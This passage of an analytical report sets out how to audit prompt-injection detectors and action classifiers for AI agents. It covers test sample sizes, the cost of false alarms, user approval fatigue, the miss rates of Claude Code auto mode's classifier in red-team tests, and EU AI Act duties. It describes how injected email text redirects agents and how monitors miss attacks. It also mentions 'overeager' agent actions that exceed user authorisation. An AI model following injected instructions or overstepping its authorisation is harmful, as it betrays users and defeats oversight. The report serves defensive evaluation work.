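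Appeals can't fill this gap. Appeals Centre Europe could document about a thousand pieces of hate speech that platforms had left up, but only because other people had seen and reported the posts. The only person who could notice an injection in an email may be the user, who asked an agent to read the mail so that they wouldn't have to. If the detector misses the injection and the agent forwards a file, the user gets no warning to respond to.

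Users' responses to warnings are weak labels as well. Someone who clicks "continue" may have checked the email or may just want to finish the task, so an auditor can't count every override as a false alarm. The responses can still help find clusters of possible false alarms. If users override nearly every warning about one airline's booking confirmations, a reviewer should read some of those confirmations.

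### An audit plan for an email and calendar agent

Imagine a company whose agent reads mail and calendars, sends messages and changes events. Its detector compares each tool output with the user's request, and the company wants to claim an FPR below 0.1% per output. The auditor could collect five samples, with sizes chosen here for illustration:

| Sample | Size | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
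| Calibration outputs | 5,000 | Mailboxes of users who agreed to take part | Set the threshold |
| Test outputs | 10,000 | Other users' mailboxes, from later weeks | FPR and blocked tasks |
| Contrasting pairs | 300 pairs | Written by the auditors from real requests | Whether the detector uses the request |
| Planted attacks | 300 for each attacker goal | Copies of test mailboxes | Detection rate |
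| Passed outputs | 2,000 | Half random, half suspicious | Kinds of attack nobody planted |

The company fixes the threshold before anyone opens the test outputs, for example at the lowest value that produces at most one false alarm in the calibration set. It also records the model version, the prompt and the definition of fit.

By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 harmless outputs (3/0.001) without a single false alarm would support the claim at 95% confidence. A test that small would fail many good detectors, though. One with a true FPR of 0.02%, five times better than required, would get through 3,000 outputs without a false alarm only 55% of the time. A larger sample leaves room for a few errors:

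| False alarms found | Harmless outputs needed to support an FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 4 | about 9,200 |

If the test used 10,000 outputs and allowed up to four false alarms, the same detector would pass about 95% of the time. Even then, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise an alarm on 2% of harmless tasks with 20 outputs.

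These sizes assume independent outputs, but one person's mail is repetitive. If m outputs come from each mailbox and errors within a mailbox have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of outputs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 outputs taken ten at a time from 1,000 mailboxes are equivalent to about 5,300 independent ones. Taken 100 at a time from 100 mailboxes, they are equivalent to about 900, too few to support the claim even if none is a false alarm. The auditor should take a little mail from many people and treat each mailbox, not each output, as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

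Reviewers can measure the false positive rate (FPR) mainly by checking the alarms, without reading all 10,000 test outputs, because attacks are so rare that nearly all outputs are harmless. Independent reviewers would judge the alarms mixed with the 2,000 passed outputs, without knowing which outputs raised alarms, and ask the user whenever a request is unclear. Any case that stays unresolved would count as disputed.

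The auditor plants attacks wherever an outsider could write, such as in message bodies, attachments and event descriptions. Some attacks should come from people who know how the detector works and can try again after a failure. If the detector catches 270 of 300 attacks on one goal, its detection rate for that goal is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 86% to 93%. Repeated versions of one attack would make the interval too narrow, for the same reason that repetitive mail would.

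The published result should give the FPR with its interval, overall and for each tool, format, language and type of request. It should also give the share of harmless tasks with at least one alarm, the detection rate for each attacker goal and the share of complete pairs that the detector got right. The auditor can report two rates, one counting disputed items as false alarms and one counting them as correct alarms. The auditor would also calculate precision for several base rates. The detector needs a new test whenever its underlying model or prompt changes.

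### What an error costs

Two detectors with the same error rates can differ greatly in usefulness, depending on what happens after an alarm. Let p be the share of tasks under attack, d the share of attacks that the detector stops and F the share of harmless tasks with a false alarm. If each stopped attack prevents harm H and each false alarm costs C, the detector is worth having when:

p × d × H > (1 − p) × F × C

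Suppose one task in 10,000 is under attack, and the detector stops 90% of attacks but also flags 2% of harmless tasks. It then prevents more harm than it causes only if an attack does at least about 220 times as much harm as a false alarm. A stolen password easily does that much harm if a false alarm wastes a few seconds, but a slightly odd summary may not if each false alarm ruins ten minutes of work.

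| Response or design | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the flagged output | The agent works without text it may need | The agent reads the injection |
| Stop the task | The user loses the work and has to start again | The agent reads the injection |
| Ask the user | An interruption, and less attention to the next warning | The agent continues with no warning |
| Refuse the action and let the agent try again | Usually a retry | The action runs |
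| Check only consequential actions | Any of the above, but less often | The action runs, and slanted answers get no check at all |
| Add fixed limits on data and actions | Any of the above, plus tasks that the limits prevent | Harm stays within the limits |

A detector that drops an output can do more damage than one that stops the task. If it removes an email about a cancelled flight, the agent may write a summary that gives no sign of the gap, and the user has no reason to look for the missing message. If the task stops, the user can at least see that something went wrong. Task Shield passes the text on with a warning, which avoids both the missing information and the stopped task, but the agent may ignore the warning.

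Checking fewer steps greatly reduces false alarms. If an email task involves 20 reads and one sent message, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless tasks when it checks every read, and in 1% when it checks only the sending. Checking only the sending lets the agent search, read and draft freely, but it misses injections that only change what the agent tells the user.

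### Whether asking the user works

Asking the user to decide unclear cases assumes that the user will look at them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for an action. Most of those actions are presumably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

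In one experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The classifier would have allowed only six of the commands that testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

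Testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The experiment didn't measure how often the testers or the classifier would have blocked a harmless command.

Still, a detector that asks about every alarm is likely to have the same problem, especially when most alarms are false. People seem to consider larger and rarer questions more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, although many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. For the email agent, this favours asking the user before a message goes to a new recipient, rather than warning them about each suspicious email. Quoting the suspicious sentence would presumably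 help too, since the testers saw only the command.

### What deployed agents use

When Chrome's User Alignment Critic vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can form a new plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user. Parker writes that, separately from the critic, the agent asks the user before it opens a banking or medical site on a fixed list or signs in with a saved password, and tries to pause before it completes a purchase or sends a message. Google tests these defences with automatically generated malicious sites, but Parker gives no error rates. Google Cloud tells business customers that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but gives no miss rate.

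Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to approve something.

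The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
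|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms and loses roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it later. They have the same weakness as appeals, since an action that nobody noticed couldn't enter the set. None involved an attacker, so 17% isn't a miss rate for injections.

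In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" had not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Vague requests in general pose the same difficulty, and Anthropic has not found a prompt change that fixes it without creating larger problems.

Anthropic also compared different inputs to the classifier, which gives some evidence on whether knowing the task helps. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so in this system the user's messages mainly reduced false alarms. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool outputs made results worse. Anthropic gives no figures for these versions.

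Withholding tool outputs from the classifier is a bigger drawback for an email agent. If a user writes "pay the bill in the attachment", the payee's name appears only in the attachment, so the classifier can't determine whether the payee in the agent's payment came from the bill, an injection or the agent's own mistake. Anthropic accepts this drawback to keep injected text away from the classifier. A separate detector scans tool outputs and adds a warning for the agent when one looks like an attack.

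When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and lets it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. This design makes a 0.4% false positive rate tolerable. If errors are independent, about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions would include at least one false alarm. Long tasks would often fail if each alarm ended the session, but with this design most false alarms require only one retry. If the classifier misreads the request, its errors could still cluster and trigger the three-block limit.

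### What outside tests add

Outside testers have examined the same system, with Anthropic paying for most of the work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of those that worked. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Apollo had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic puts the overall miss rate on these attacks at 7%, down from 12%. Holding back attacks is worth copying because developers can't tune a detector to examples they have never seen.

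Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against the same models with the checks off was only 0.09%, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts. A test can't measure how well a detector works if the agent resists nearly every attack without it.

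The comparison with a competitor is more informative about action checks. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in a mode that reviews actions automatically. If nothing else differed between the modes, the review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of the review.

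An independent test of Anthropic's Claude Code auto mode produced a far worse result. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios about four routine software tasks, such as cleaning up branches. They varied how specific the request was, how much an action could affect and how risky it was. Of the 253 actions the agent took, 142 should have been blocked, but 115 of those went through, a miss rate of 81%. The false positive rate was 19.8%.

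The gap between 17% and 81% has several possible explanations. The researchers deliberately varied how clear the requests were, whereas somebody had already recognised Anthropic's cases as wrong. An end-to-end rate may also include actions that never reach the classifier, such as edits inside the project. The labels came from an LLM in the same family as the agent, with some human checking. An auditor would want the rate for each type of request, because a classifier that does well on explicit requests and badly on vague ones can produce either figure, depending on the mix.

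### Combining a detector with fixed limits

A detector can be combined with rules that don't depend on its judgement. Chrome limits which websites the agent may read from and which it may act on during a task. In the full design, the planning model receives only pages from sites the agent may read, and information from those pages can't leak to sites where the agent may not act. The first release tracks only the sites where the agent may both read and act. A model with no access to untrusted web content selects the relevant sites, so an injected instruction can't simply add the attacker's site to the list. Parker argues that such limits are easier to audit than a model's judgement.

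Claude Code similarly lets users and companies list actions that the agent must never take or must always ask about. According to Anthropic's documentation, those rules apply before the classifier runs. For the email agent, a rule might forbid sending attachments to addresses that the user has never written to. A planted instruction that went undetected could still produce a bad reply to a colleague, but it could no longer make the agent send files to a stranger.

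CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from planning altogether, and it failed every AgentDyn task. Limits on where data can go are less restrictive because the agent can still replan within them. They suit email better than a fixed plan would, though this is a judgement based on the designs, not a measured result.

Stacking detectors helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If one detector misses 10% of attacks and a second misses 17%, the two together miss 1.7% only if their errors are independent. If the second misses every attack that the first misses, they miss 10% together. Anthropic argues that its two layers reinforce each other because the classifier never receives the injected text. That is plausible for crude attacks, but an injection that asks for something close to the user's request could get past both. The auditor should run the same planted attacks through the whole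 system and report the combined miss rate.

### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use as sensitive, as it does filtering job applications, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU safety laws that require an outside assessment. An agent that reads applications and ranks candidates would probably be high-risk, but a private email assistant normally would not. Systems in an Annex III area can be exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do only a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people.

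The provider's claims about the system also matter. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed as suitable for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless all its materials consistently exclude them; a single line in the terms of service is not enough. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft applies the same principle to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

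A detector inside a high-risk agent is part of that agent, so the agent's provider has to show that the whole system complies. If another company supplies the detector, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A provider who downloads an open detector may therefore have to do all the testing alone.

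The detector is less likely to count as a safety component in its own right. The amended definition covers components meant to prevent risks to the health and safety of people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. For critical infrastructure, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, and a detector that protects an inbox from data theft looks like one of these. A detector may be treated differently if a missed injection could hurt someone. For example, the European Commission counts a system that decides which farmland to spray with chemicals as a safety component, because an error could endanger people nearby. By the same reasoning, a detector that keeps planted instructions from redirecting the sprayer might qualify, if the sprayer falls under one of the listed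 product laws.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 113 to change when the rules apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

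### What Articles 14 and 15 require

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the current wording of Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

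An approval button satisfies the Act's requirement about overriding, but it probably doesn't make oversight effective if users approve nearly everything, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. A provider could make a better case by asking for approval rarely, showing users the text that caused the alarm, and testing whether they refuse planted attacks. The Act doesn't prescribe any of these steps, which are an inference from the experiment.

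Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Like the DSA, the Act does not specify what level is appropriate. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand, so they cannot choose the threshold after seeing the results. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could reduce accuracy. For a detector, those could include long tasks, unfamiliar formats and requests that delegate decisions to a document.

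High-risk systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Article 15(5) calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. A planted instruction fits this description well, though the paragraph doesn't mention prompt injection. A detector is one way to meet this duty. Because the duty applies to the system as a whole, an agent whose detector misses half of the attacks might still comply if fixed limits keep the missed attacks harmless.

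### Which designs leave records that an auditor can use

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace how a system functioned and identify risks. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, say otherwise. The article doesn't specify what a detector should record. To check a detector's verdict, an auditor would need the request, the content or action, the score, the threshold, the model and prompt versions, and what the system and the user did next.

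Detector designs differ in how much evidence they leave for an auditor. A filter that drops flagged text destroys that evidence unless it keeps a copy. AgentWatcher's quotations give a reviewer more to check than the flag and score from OpenAI's guardrail. AlignSentinel gives no reasons, but it runs on open models, so an auditor with the same inputs and trained classifier could reproduce its scores.

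Checks on actions produce short records that are easy to compare with the request. If the checks leave out tool outputs, as those in Chrome and Claude Code do, an auditor can see that an action didn't fit the request but not what caused it. Tracing the cause, as AgentTracer does, requires the full session log. User confirmations add a record of a click, which is weak evidence that the user reviewed the action. Fixed limits are the easiest to audit because an auditor can compare the log directly with the rule.

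The records also have to include what the detector let through, or nobody can look for misses. Metadata alone is not enough, as the DSA's Transparency Database shows. Keeping every email in full would create a privacy problem, because most senders never agreed to it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep scores for everything, and the full text only for alarms, consequential actions and a random sample of the rest.
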